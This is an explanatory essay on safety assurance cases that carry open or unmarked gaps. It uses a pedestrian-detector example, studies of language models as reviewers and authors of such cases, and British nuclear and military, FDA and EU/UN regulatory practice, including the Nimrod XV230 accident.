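The hospital example supports Burton's argument, since a careful team missed a hazard that became visible only in clinical use. SMIRK, however, shows that some uncertainty comes from the learned model rather than from complex surroundings. Its environment is about as simple as an environment can be, yet its safety cage behaved very differently on two sets of simulated images. In this case, the developers could measure the model's uncertainty by testing on images they hadn't used before.

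More testing can reduce that kind of uncertainty to a low level. If the carmaker tests its detector in 3,000 independent encounters with pedestrians in snow and it misses nobody, the carmaker can be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than about one in 1,000 such pedestrians. With 30,000 encounters and no misses, that limit would be about one in 10,000. The limit never reaches zero, but the carmaker can decide how low it needs to be and plan enough tests to get there.

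The calculation assumes that future encounters will be like the tested ones, which no amount of testing before launch can guarantee. Burton's argument is strongest here. It gives the carmaker a reason to leave part of G5 open, but not G7, which winter tests could largely settle. Even for G5, it explains only why some doubt will remain, and the carmaker still has to show that this doubt is small enough to accept.

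## Gaps that carry no mark, and how reviewers find them

In the pedestrian detector's case, G5 and G7 have hollow diamonds, so a regulator who reads the whole diagram knows that support is missing there. G3, the claim that the training data are adequate, has no diamond because it rests on an audit of the images and their labels. Suppose the carmaker did that audit in March, and in May added its few images of fog and snow, which a new contractor had labelled, before training the model. The audit was careful, but it did not cover the new images. If the contractor failed to label people half hidden by snow, the model may have learned to ignore them.

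On the diagram, G3 looks as finished as G2 and G6, which makes its gap more dangerous than the one at G7. A regulator can respond to the gap at G7 by asking for winter tests, keeping the cars off the road in snow or refusing approval. The gap at G3 will prompt no such response unless someone opens the audit report and compares its date with the date of the training run.

Other kinds of gap can also go unmarked.

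| What is missing | Example from the detector's case | Why there is no mark |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard | No claim covers false alarms, in which the car brakes hard for nobody | GSN can't mark a claim that nobody wrote |
| A side condition | G6 and G7 establish G4 only if they also cover driving at night | The diamond can't go on an arrow |
| A reasoning step | The audit may show that the labels are correct, but G3 also needs enough images of the right kinds | G3 has evidence beneath it |
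| Relevant evidence | The audit is older than the snow images | G3 has evidence beneath it |

### Leaps of faith

SCSC warns authors about "leaps of faith", which are steps too large for a reader to follow. In its example, the top goal is that an industrial press is acceptably safe to operate, and the only goal beneath it is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. The author fixes this by adding a strategy of addressing all the identified operating hazards, and a goal about one of them, the risk of operators trapping their hands in the drive machinery. The claim about the cage then supports this narrower goal.

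SCSC treats the leap mainly as a failure to explain, like a mathematician not showing their working. But repairing it can also expose a real gap, because once the strategy mentions all the identified hazards, a reader will ask about any that are missing.

Authors can also jump straight from a goal to evidence. SCSC gives the example of a goal that a plant meets a requirement for defence in depth, supported only by a reference to the plant's design. G3 has the same problem. The carmaker could put three goals between G3 and the audit: the labels are correct, the images cover the operating domain, and the audited data are the data used for training. When looking for evidence for the third goal, the author would discover that it is false and have to arrange another audit. If the author had no evidence for it, they would mark the goal with a diamond, which would make the gap visible.

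Two other mistakes have a similar effect. An author may hide a claim inside a strategy, for example by writing "argument over the stages of development, given that production cars use the test cameras". The part about the cameras is a claim, but no goal states it, so nobody has to support it. A term may also change its meaning between a claim and its support. SCSC's example is a claim about "software" whose support covers application software but not the operating system. In the detector's argument, "pedestrian" might include wheelchair users in G1 but not in the labels behind G6.

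### GSN's staged review

SCSC sets out a review in four steps, followed by an audit of the evidence. The table applies it to G3.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Result for G3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Argument comprehension | Identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence | Passes |
| 2. Well-formedness | Looks for loops, claims without support, and evidence with no clear role | Passes |
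| 3. Expressive sufficiency | Asks whether the author has explained enough for the reader to understand the argument | May fail, because "the training data" could mean the data from March or May |
| 4. Criticism and defeat | Asks whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion | Fails if the reviewer knows about the images added in May |
| 5. Evidence audit | Checks that the evidence exists, supports the claim and is trustworthy | Fails once the reviewer compares the report with the training records |

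The first four steps run from easiest to hardest, and each depends on the ones before it. SCSC advises reviewers to stop if a problem at one step would undermine the later ones, since an argument may look weak only because its author explained it badly. However, a reviewer who follows this order and runs out of time will have finished the steps least likely to find the gap in G3. Reviewers often lose time before they start because they have to extract the argument from the documents, which SCSC calls "industrial archaeology".

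For the fourth step, SCSC lists six attributes to examine: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. G3 fails on relevance. SCSC gives a very similar example of a subtle relevance problem, in which tests of an earlier version of some software support a claim about a later version. Dependency is a problem when two apparently separate items of evidence share a flaw, such as the same faulty model of the system. Robustness is how well the conclusion withstands small changes in the evidence. A detector that only just meets its accuracy target is less reassuring than one that comfortably exceeds it, unless the test was deliberately pessimistic.

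Reviewers also have to look for facts that the author left out. SCSC gives the example of inferring that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph. The inference fails if the vehicle is on a private road, but someone who doesn't know about the road will find nothing wrong with the argument. Similarly, only someone who knows about the May images will question G3. SCSC considers this search one of the hardest parts of reviewing because it has no natural end, and tells reviewers to use judgement about which exceptions to pursue.

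### What a program can check

The well-formedness step depends only on the argument's structure, so software can do much of it. The other steps mostly require someone to understand what the words mean.

| A program can check whether | A person has to judge whether |
|---|---|
| A goal has nothing beneath it | The evidence beneath a goal supports it |
| Placeholders in curly brackets remain | The words that replaced them are true |
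| The argument contains a loop | Two items of evidence are really independent |
| Two elements have the same identifier | A term keeps the same meaning throughout |
| Part of the argument is disconnected from the rest | The argument leaves out a hazard |

Better records can turn some of these judgements into simple checks. If the audit report and the trained model both recorded the data set version, a program could compare the two and flag G3 immediately. But a person or a more flexible tool first has to realise that the versions might differ, because a program like this only finds repeats of known mistakes.

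### Language models as reviewers

Large language models can read the text of a case as well as its structure. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked four of them to review four assurance cases using the first four steps of SCSC's process. They tried three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request with step-by-step instructions, and the same instructions with an example of a finished review. They ran each combination five times and collected 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

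These are the average usefulness ratings when the prompt included both instructions and an example.

| Model | Well-formedness | Criticism and defeat |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.35 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 2.55 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.5 | 3.55 |

All four models did better on well-formedness, which ordinary software can largely check already, though for Gemini the difference was tiny. They still made mistakes that a short program would avoid. Every model missed some undeveloped elements. In a case about a painkiller infusion pump, an unsupported goal about overdosing the patient had the same label as a supported goal about underdosing. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the first as unsupported, but Gemini reported both.

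Another of the cases, about the security of messaging software, had real unmarked gaps. Its published diagram omits the support for some goals to save space, and Yu and colleagues counted no marks for unfinished parts in it. The models didn't reliably find those goals either.

The models also scored the quality of each case, and their scores agreed about as often as chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa was between −0.16 and 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A carmaker could therefore get a different score by switching models.

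The study has no list of the real flaws in each case, so it can't show what share of them the models found. The ratings are one person's opinion of the reviews. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so they would probably miss fewer undeveloped goals. A better model would still have trouble with G3 if it were given only the argument, because it would need the audit report and the training records to catch the outdated audit. Yu and colleagues didn't give the models the documents that the cases cite, and the models often wrongly flagged those documents as problems.

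### Doubts that people and models find

Engineers can also have a model suggest defeaters and then decide which ones matter. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports two evaluations of this approach. In one, three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters, and in the other, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Generated defeaters that practitioners added to their cases | About 32% |
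| Generated defeaters that stated concretely what was wrong, where and why | About 52% |
| Generated defeaters too irrelevant or incoherent to repair | About 5% |
| Defeaters in the user study that only the people identified | About 23% |
| Defeaters in the user study that only the model identified | About 30% |

Practitioners had to read about three suggestions for each one they kept, which seems worthwhile for doubts they would otherwise have missed. The last two rows are the best reason to use both. They also show that people working on a case overlook doubts that they accept as worth recording once they see them. But eight practitioners is a small sample, and adding a doubt to a case doesn't prove that the doubt exposed a real flaw. The figures also exclude doubts that both the people and the model missed.

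Viger argues that this is a relatively safe use of language models, because a mistaken defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. The engineers waste some time, but the system doesn't become more dangerous. This is true as long as they keep looking for doubts themselves. If they treat the model's list as complete, a short list will give them false confidence.

Viger's team is also testing whether a model can identify the parts of a case that need attention after a system changes. This would suit G3, whose evidence became outdated when the carmaker added images. Early tests went well for tightly constrained changes, such as replacing every copy of one argument pattern with another, but adding snow images to a training set is less predictable.

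### Assurance cases as graphs

In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) used models that learn from both the wording of a case's elements and the connections between them. They collected 46 cases written by people and 217 generated by GPT-4o.

In the first experiment, the models predicted whether an arrow joined two elements. When trained only on human-written cases, the best model ranked a real link above a false one about 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it was trained only on generated cases, the figure fell to 67%. A tool like this could point reviewers to a missing or unusual arrow, but it would probably rank the arrow from G3 to the audit highly, because an audit of training data is what one would expect there.

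In the second experiment, the models had to tell generated cases from human ones. The best classified about 97% of the 72 test cases correctly, but always answering "generated" would have scored 85%, because 61 of the cases were generated. The generated cases originally had no recorded links, so the researchers had GPT-4o infer them. Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledge that their models may have learned to recognise that process. They present the method as a way to analyse structure, and a case that looks human-written can still have a gap.

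### Language models that write cases from patterns

Some researchers also use language models to write the cases. In *SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024), the user supplies a pattern and information about a particular system. GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo fills in the blanks, the tool draws the result as a GSN diagram, and the user corrects it. The paper's experiment tests a different feature, which recognises the pattern behind an existing case.

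According to Ikhwantri and Marijan, the team's earlier study, from 2024, compared the text of generated elements with human-written ones, using exact matches and two scores for similar wording, but did not assess how the elements were connected. A generated element can closely match the wording of a human-written one without supporting the same claim. For example, "The auditors checked the images added in May" and "The auditors checked the images added in March" share seven of their eight words, but only the first would support G3.

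Ikhwantri and Marijan compared cases generated by GPT-4o with human ones and concluded that the model reproduces content more reliably than structure. In two collections, they matched 99% and 75% of the human elements to generated ones. The links between elements agreed much less, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 out of 1. However, their published formula pairs elements without requiring any minimum similarity, so a model can score well just by writing enough elements. In the collection with the 75% score, the generated cases averaged about 17 elements and the human ones about 24, a ratio of 71%. The content scores may therefore mostly reflect the number of elements generated. The link scores are also doubtful because they rely on the same pairs.

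None of these measurements shows whether a generated claim has support. In GSN, a solution is only a reference to evidence, so a model can replace "{Audit report}" with "Audit of all training images and labels" whether or not anyone has done that audit. The replacement also removes the triangle that marked the placeholder, so if nobody has done the audit, the diagram no longer marks the gap. AMLAS patterns are especially vulnerable to this because all their solutions are placeholders for evidence that only the developer can produce.

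Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, 14 of them about assurance cases and defeaters. They warn that models produce plausible but unsupported claims, and that scores for similar wording don't measure whether a safety document is correct. They propose keeping the source evidence, assumptions and review status with every generated statement, and having an expert inspect the evidence before accepting it. Under this proposal, the carmaker would leave the triangle on a solution until someone had attached the report and read it.

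### Should reviewers rely on automated review?

The main argument for automated review is the volume of material. Yu and colleagues note that a safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 documents. Few reviewers can read all of it closely, and a carmaker that retrains its detector has to repeat much of the work each time. A model can be rerun on the whole case after every change, and Viger's results suggest it will raise some doubts the engineers missed.

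The main objection is that fluent text can hide a gap. Viger gives the example of an engineer who asks a model whether a car's automated braking is safe at night and gets the answer that it is, thanks to infrared sensors that the car does not have. Something similar could happen if the carmaker used a model to fill the gap between G3 and the audit. The output might include the sentence "the audited data are identical to the data used for training". The argument would read better, and a reviewer would be less likely to ask about the dates because the new sentence would seem to account for them.

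An engineer who had to write that sentence might have checked it and found it was false. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) asks whether people produce good cases because they struggle or despite it. If engineers discover gaps through that struggle, a tool that removes it could produce tidier cases for systems that are less safe.

Research hasn't settled how much weight to give this objection. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) set out to see "whether there was any science behind the buzz". Yu and colleagues report that Graydon and Lehman concluded a definitive answer needs more research.

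The objection is much stronger against models that write or approve arguments than against models that only question them. A carmaker could reasonably use ordinary software for the structural checks and a language model to suggest doubts, while people read the evidence and decide whether each doubt has an answer. It could also measure how much its reviewers miss by planting known flaws in a copy of the case. If a reviewer, human or AI, found only 14 of 20 planted outdated reports, the carmaker should not treat a review that finds none as proof that the evidence is current. Real gaps may be harder to find than planted ones, so the true miss rate could be higher than 30%.

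## Unfinished safety cases in nuclear, defence and medical device regulation

British nuclear and military regulators have long accepted safety cases with known gaps, so there is precedent for a carmaker seeking approval before its winter tests. The regulators mostly accept these gaps at stages when the system can't yet hurt anyone. They divide a project into stages, specify how complete the safety case must be at each one, and withhold permission for the next stage until the case is that complete.

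### Hold points in nuclear licensing

A company needs a site licence before it can build a nuclear reactor in Great Britain, but it doesn't need a finished safety case to get one. According to *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the applicant must show that the site is suitable and its organisation can manage safety. The report that justifies construction can come later. ONR sees advantages in granting the licence early, because the licence brings later design work under its control. The licence it granted for the Sizewell C power station in Suffolk did not permit nuclear construction to start, according to The Construction Index's *Sizewell C secures nuclear site licence*.

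ONR controls the later steps through hold points, which ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) defines as points in a project beyond which the licensee can't proceed until ONR releases them. These are the typical hold points for a new reactor.

| Activity that needs ONR's permission | Safety report | What can still be open |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring the first concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety | Pre-construction safety report | Confirmatory work, if the report identifies it |
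| Commissioning, including bringing fuel to the site | Pre-commissioning and pre-operational safety reports | Shortfalls with a plan to resolve them, and anything the licensee can't demonstrate until the next stage, with reasons |
| Starting operation, such as a reactor's first chain reaction | A safety case for operation | Very little, because ONR expects fully developed arguments and evidence |

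At every stage, ONR expects the licensee to resolve issues left over from earlier stages, or to justify going ahead and provide a plan for resolving them. But ONR's list of symptoms of a poor safety case includes shortfalls that the licensee could readily fix but has deferred to "a forward action plan with uncertain timescales". G7, the claim that the pedestrian detector is robust in weather absent from the test set, would fit that description if the carmaker promised winter tests without setting a date.

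ONR starts its hold points with concrete because construction can close off safer options, even though a half-built reactor with no fuel can't release radiation. A licensee that had already laid the foundations could argue that a better design was now too expensive. The carmaker could make the same argument against adding a thermal camera for fog if it had already built thousands of cars without one.

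ONR can set a hold point using *primary powers*, which come from the licence conditions and make disobedience an offence, or *derived powers*, which come from the licensee's own procedures and have no statutory basis. Derived powers are more flexible, and ONR can fall back on its primary powers if the licensee ignores a hold point set this way. ONR's standard licence conditions also let it order a licensee to halt construction. The due dates in a carmaker's log of open claims would have no comparable force unless someone could stop the cars when a date passed.

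### Issues that block construction and findings that don't

A reactor designer can ask ONR to assess a design before anyone applies to build it. This voluntary process, called Generic Design Assessment (GDA), deliberately leaves some questions open. *Guidance on the Management of GDA Outcomes* (2010), published by the regulators of the time, HSE and the Environment Agency, explained that full details of the first reactors weren't available when the process started and still wouldn't be when it ended. Companies normally settle some of these details during procurement and construction.

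Under ONR's guidance on the process, open questions that hold up construction are GDA Issues, and the rest are Assessment Findings.

| | GDA Issue | Assessment Finding |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's judgement | The concern is significant but resolvable | The case is sufficient for now but will need more evidence |
| Deadline | Before ONR will consider permitting construction | During detailed design, procurement, construction or commissioning |
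| Who has to act | Normally the designer | The company that holds the site licence |
| What ONR needs now | A credible plan with timescales | A reason why the evidence has to wait |

A design with unresolved GDA Issues can get only an interim acceptance. If ONR finds a shortfall it considers unacceptable, the design gets no acceptance at all.

An issue can be made an Assessment Finding if resolving it depends on the site or the licensee's choices, requires more detail than a designer could reasonably provide, or needs a plant that is already under construction. There is a similar reason to leave G5, the claim that the detector's performance holds after deployment, unfinished, because the evidence has to come from cars in use. This reason doesn't apply to G7, since the carmaker could test the existing model in snow.

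GDA is a good precedent for letting a *project* continue with open claims, but a weak one for letting a *system* operate with them. An Assessment Finding can stay open while the reactor is still being designed or built, with more hold points ahead, whereas G5 would stay open while the cars drove past pedestrians.

### Reactors that operate with a known shortfall

Nuclear plants sometimes operate with gaps in their safety cases. Licensees have to review them periodically, normally at least every ten years, and a review may show that the case can't justify operation until the next review. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation then expects the licensee to have an adequate case for the time being and a strategy for managing safety until a set shutdown date. The strategy should consider engineering improvements and operating restrictions, and include any research needed to reduce the uncertainty.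 If a shortfall compromises safety now, the licensee has to act immediately, even if the review isn't finished.

A deadline is most useful when the activity must stop unless an extension is agreed. At Hinkley Point B, the maintenance schedule required each reactor to shut down for inspection three years after ONR consented to its last start-up. For Reactor 4, ONR gave that consent on 25 May 2018. To run the reactor until 24 May 2022, a year longer than the schedule allowed, the operator had to request ONR's agreement. The operator had to justify the extra year, so ONR did not have to prove that the reactor was unsafe.

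### Staged safety cases for military aircraft

The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) requires a safety case for almost every aircraft on the military register. The MAA's *RA 1205* sets out how the case develops.

| Stage | What can be open | Who has to agree | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Most of the evidence, if the report sets out the claims, the arguments and the work that will support them | The future operator endorses the report, and the MAA scrutinises it | The project can submit its outline business case |
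| Acquisition basis | Much of the evidence, but the report has to show that safety influenced the design or what will make up for it | The same | The project can submit its full business case |
| Live | Nothing that the claim of safe operation depends on | The MAA reviews the case, and the operator takes ownership of it | The aircraft can go on the register and fly |

The safety case has one owner at a time. A senior official who runs the project owns it first, then hands it to the person responsible for operating the aircraft. The handover must happen before in-service flying puts anyone's life at risk, so the person who accepts the risk also accepts the case. The new owner must formally review the case at least every 12 months.

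Test flights are dangerous, and the safety case for service uses their results as evidence. The MAA therefore requires a separate safety case for development flying. This case has to cover only the planned tests, whereas the case for service might have to cover poor weather anywhere in the world and any qualified front-line crew, so the development case can be complete while the service case still has gaps.

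The carmaker could do the same for G7 by writing a short safety case for driving in snow on a closed track, with a trained driver ready to brake and dummies instead of pedestrians. That case wouldn't need G7 to be true, and the tests would provide evidence for G7.

### The FDA's guidance on infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver fluids, including drugs, into a patient's body. In the United States, a manufacturer can bring a pump to market through the 510(k) process by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale (RAPS, *Tired of problems with infusion pumps*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to clear the pump.

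FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends that makers include a safety assurance case in these submissions for any new or modified pump. According to an FDA document about the paperwork involved, the case should show how the maker has dealt with hazardous situations, including those caused by software, electrical faults, the pump's surroundings and the way people use it.

The FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2014) explains part of the motivation. Analyses of pump problems had shown that makers could correct many design faults during verification and validation. These gaps were more like G7 than G5, because makers could close them before selling the pumps.

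The process has no series of hold points like those for a reactor. Once the FDA clears a pump, the maker can sell it, so there is no later approval stage at which to resolve a claim that is still open. A major change to the pump may lead to a new submission. Otherwise, once pumps are treating patients, the FDA depends on adverse event reports and manufacturer inspections, which the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* describes as an important way of finding problems with pumps on the market. The guidance's recommendations are also weaker than the conditions in a nuclear licence.

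### When is it reasonable to accept an open claim?

A regulator can respond to an open claim by refusing permission until the claim has support. It can also accept the case conditionally and let the activity go ahead under a restriction, until a deadline, or with a named person responsible for supplying the missing evidence. A useful comparison between these options is what happens if that evidence is never produced.

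| Response | Example for the pedestrian detector | If the evidence never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Block | No launch until winter tests support G7 | The cars never launch |
| Restriction | The cars launch but stay off the road in fog and snow | The restriction stays |
| Deadline | Permission lasts six months unless fleet data support G5 | The cars stop |
| Named owner | The fleet monitoring team is responsible for G5 | The cars keep driving, unless someone intervenes |

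The first three conditions are safe by default, at least if the restriction works and the cars are safe enough to drive until the deadline. A named owner is the weakest condition by itself. It works for Assessment Findings because ONR can refuse to release a later hold point if the licensee hasn't dealt with them. The carmaker has no hold point after launch, so the fleet monitoring team would need the authority to withdraw the cars.

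Regulators can also combine the conditions. For G5, they might sensibly require a small fleet, a named owner and a permission that expires. These conditions do not make G5 true, but they limit how many people are exposed, and for how long, if it is false.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe and ignited; enemy fire was not involved. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called it the biggest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War.

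BAE Systems, a defence company, had recently drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence (MOD) team responsible for the aircraft, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, published his independent review of the accident in 2009. An extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

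BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary as reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlapped, so together they made up less than 70% of the hazards. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving that same hot pipe, was in both groups, and BAE Systems had not properly assessed it.

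The review found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the MOD team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had properly completed the safety case and that they could sign it off. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says the MOD accepted the work with little scrutiny or challenge, and quotes the review's regret that the MOD and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

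The safety case would also have been awkward to check. ONR, which reproduces the review's criticisms for its inspectors, notes that people could access the full case from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. Operators at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, didn't know that the original safety case existed.

The review's best-known criticism is that the case "missed the key dangers", but the case did list the fire hazard, as H73, and marked it as unfinished, much as a hollow diamond marks an unfinished goal in GSN. Further work on that entry could have exposed the danger, but the people who signed off the case didn't act on the mark.

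A signature on a safety case report may also mean less than it appears to. One MOD procedure for these reports defines agreeing to a document as agreeing that it fairly represents the current situation "within the scope of knowledge of the signatory". Under this definition, someone who had never looked at the list of open hazards could honestly agree to a report.

### Stricter control of open items

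One lesson from the Nimrod is that authorities need tighter rules about open items, and hazard H73 is strong evidence for this. If the MOD had refused to accept any safety case with an unclassified hazard that could destroy the aircraft, anyone who checked the hazard list would have found a reason to reject the case, whatever BAE Systems said at the meetings.

Strict rules can encourage people to close items only on paper, but that risk isn't a good reason to accept unclassified hazards. The review found that BAE Systems rushed the work and cut corners, and a company like that might have responded to a ban by marking H73 as closed. The carmaker could similarly get rid of G7 by turning it into an assumption. But to close H73, somebody would have had to write down why the fire risk was tolerable, and a reviewer could then have compared that statement with the aircraft, whereas the status "Open"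 gave reviewers nothing to check.

A better objection to a rule against all open items is that some evidence can't exist yet. Such a rule would prevent the test flights needed to close those items. ONR's rules for design assessment and the MAA's separate case for development flying both avoid this problem by requiring an explanation of why the evidence must come later and limiting what can happen until then.

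### Safety cases and confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. The Haddon-Cave review criticised safety cases that become "self-fulfilling prophesies" because they argue that an aircraft is safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe. It proposed "Risk Cases" instead. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* says these should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

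Haddon-Cave also recommended an article by Tim Kelly about traps in writing safety cases. Kelly warned that complex, colourful diagrams can make writers and readers overconfident. Another trap he described is a GSN goal that claims all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to the hazard log, when the real argument is less straightforward. Rushby's small example from the GSN standard has a goal with almost the same wording, but a separate argument for each hazard follows.

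Defenders of safety cases can reply that this is a fault of bad cases, and that a good one includes a search for reasons it might be wrong. ONR expects licensees to set out in the case its potential weaknesses and how they are dealing with outstanding issues. Eliminative argumentation goes further by structuring the argument mainly around doubts. The MAA still requires safety cases, which suggests that British military regulators blamed how people had used the method more than the method itself.

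But instructions to be balanced don't seem to be enough. Years after the review, a Military Aviation Authority notice reported that recent audits had found people still had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially when the military was acquiring new aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) also warned that inconsistent use of the term "safety case" could lead to ineffective safety management. These findings suggest that the problems with the Nimrod case weren't unique to BAE Systems, though they don't show that another method would have done better.

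Confirmation bias, too, only partly explains what happened to H73. The people who wrote the safety case recorded the hazard as open, so they hadn't persuaded themselves that it was under control. Bias more plausibly explains why the people who accepted the case did so, since they may have expected it to show that a familiar aircraft was safe. The facts therefore support stricter control more directly, but control only works if the person applying it is willing to find a problem.

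For exceptional decisions, such as accepting a temporary increase in risk to achieve a long-term reduction, ONR lets the decision-maker consult other senior inspectors. Each must state in writing whether they support the proposed decision, and they can't discuss it with each other until all have responded. A regulator could review the detector's open claims in a similar way, by having two inspectors read the log separately before either hears the carmaker's presentation.

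## Approval of machine learning systems with open claims

A regulator can approve an ML system with an open claim only if the rules allow it, and not all rules for ML require an assurance case. Where they don't, the regulator may never see G5 and G7 stated as unsupported claims. To find the gap, someone reading the technical file would have to notice that the test images contain no snow.

| Rules | Must the maker submit an assurance case? | Status in early December 2026 |
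|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Yes | Passed a vote in June 2026 but not yet in force |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 on the same subject | Yes, where a country adopts it | Non-binding template |
| European guidance on ML in aviation | No, the applicant works through a list of objectives | Guidance, with detailed specifications proposed in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | No, but it requires technical documentation | In force, though the rules for high-risk AI in products apply only from August 2028 |
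| EU Machinery Regulation | No, but it requires technical documentation | Applies from January 2027, with AI requirements due by August 2028 |
| The FDA's predetermined change control plans | No | Optional for makers, under a US law of 2022 |

### The UN rules on driverless vehicles

If the pedestrian detector is part of a system that does all the driving, the carmaker's closest match is the UN framework of June 2026, which consists of two texts based on the same technical requirements. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ. Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, which recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

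After the June vote on Regulation 185, the United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. If too few object, it takes effect at the end of January 2027, so no authority can have approved a car under it yet. The European Union has its own type-approval rules for automated driving. Under these rules, authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept and test results and receive data from cars in use.

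Under both UN texts, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this with a safety case, and the authority reviews the case's claims, arguments and evidence. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the authority can also require audits or further tests to substantiate the claims.

The burden of proof is therefore on the manufacturer. Authorities will audit whether its test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, which include snow in a city that gets it every winter. An empty G7 would be very hard to defend while snow remains in the operating domain. G5 would be easier to defend, because the manufacturer has to demonstrate the absence of *unreasonable* risk, which leaves room for some doubt about future performance. The authority has to decide how much doubt to accept.

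Comparing a system with a human driver may not help an approval authority decide whether to approve it. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, calls the comparison insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation* warns that goals like this can be reduced to whatever is easiest to measure. In thick fog, for example, a careful driver slows down or stays at home, so a detector that detects people as well as that driver does could still be unsafe at 50 km/h.

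Officials are still working on how to assess the evidence. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions. The European Commission listed testing a safety case's suitability as further work. Japan asked how the rules should deal with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such a car might have no separate pedestrian detector, so its maker would have nothing to write G6 about. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* lists guidance submitted in November on the structure of safety cases and how to provide evidence for each requirement.

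### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far concentrated on ML systems that assist a person, such as a pilot (Level 1), or cooperate with one (Level 2). The second issue of EASA's concept paper gives guidance for both levels. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates the second issue to 6 March 2024 and shows a third on the agency's roadmap.

The concept paper sets objectives instead of requiring an assurance case. Several concern "learning assurance", which is evidence that the data and the training process were sound. An applicant that can only partly meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability can add a layer of protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. This layer can't make up for a missing safety assessment, so the agency would accept some uncertainty about how a model works but not about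 what happens to the aircraft if the model fails.

EASA's next step is NPA 2025-07, a proposal that is not yet binding. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates it to 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), it covers Levels 1 and 2, and the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

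### The EU AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but many of its obligations start later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the later start to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

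Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will need a risk management system, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. Articles 9 and 10 come closest to addressing missing evidence. Article 9 requires providers to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and Article 10 requires them to identify gaps in their data that prevent compliance and ways to address them. A test set with no snow would have such a gap. But a provider could record the gap in a data report without tracing how it affects the claim that the product is safe, a connection that an assurance case shows.

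Buxbaum and Kever propose including an assurance argument in the certification of AI safety components. The law is compatible with their proposal but doesn't require it.

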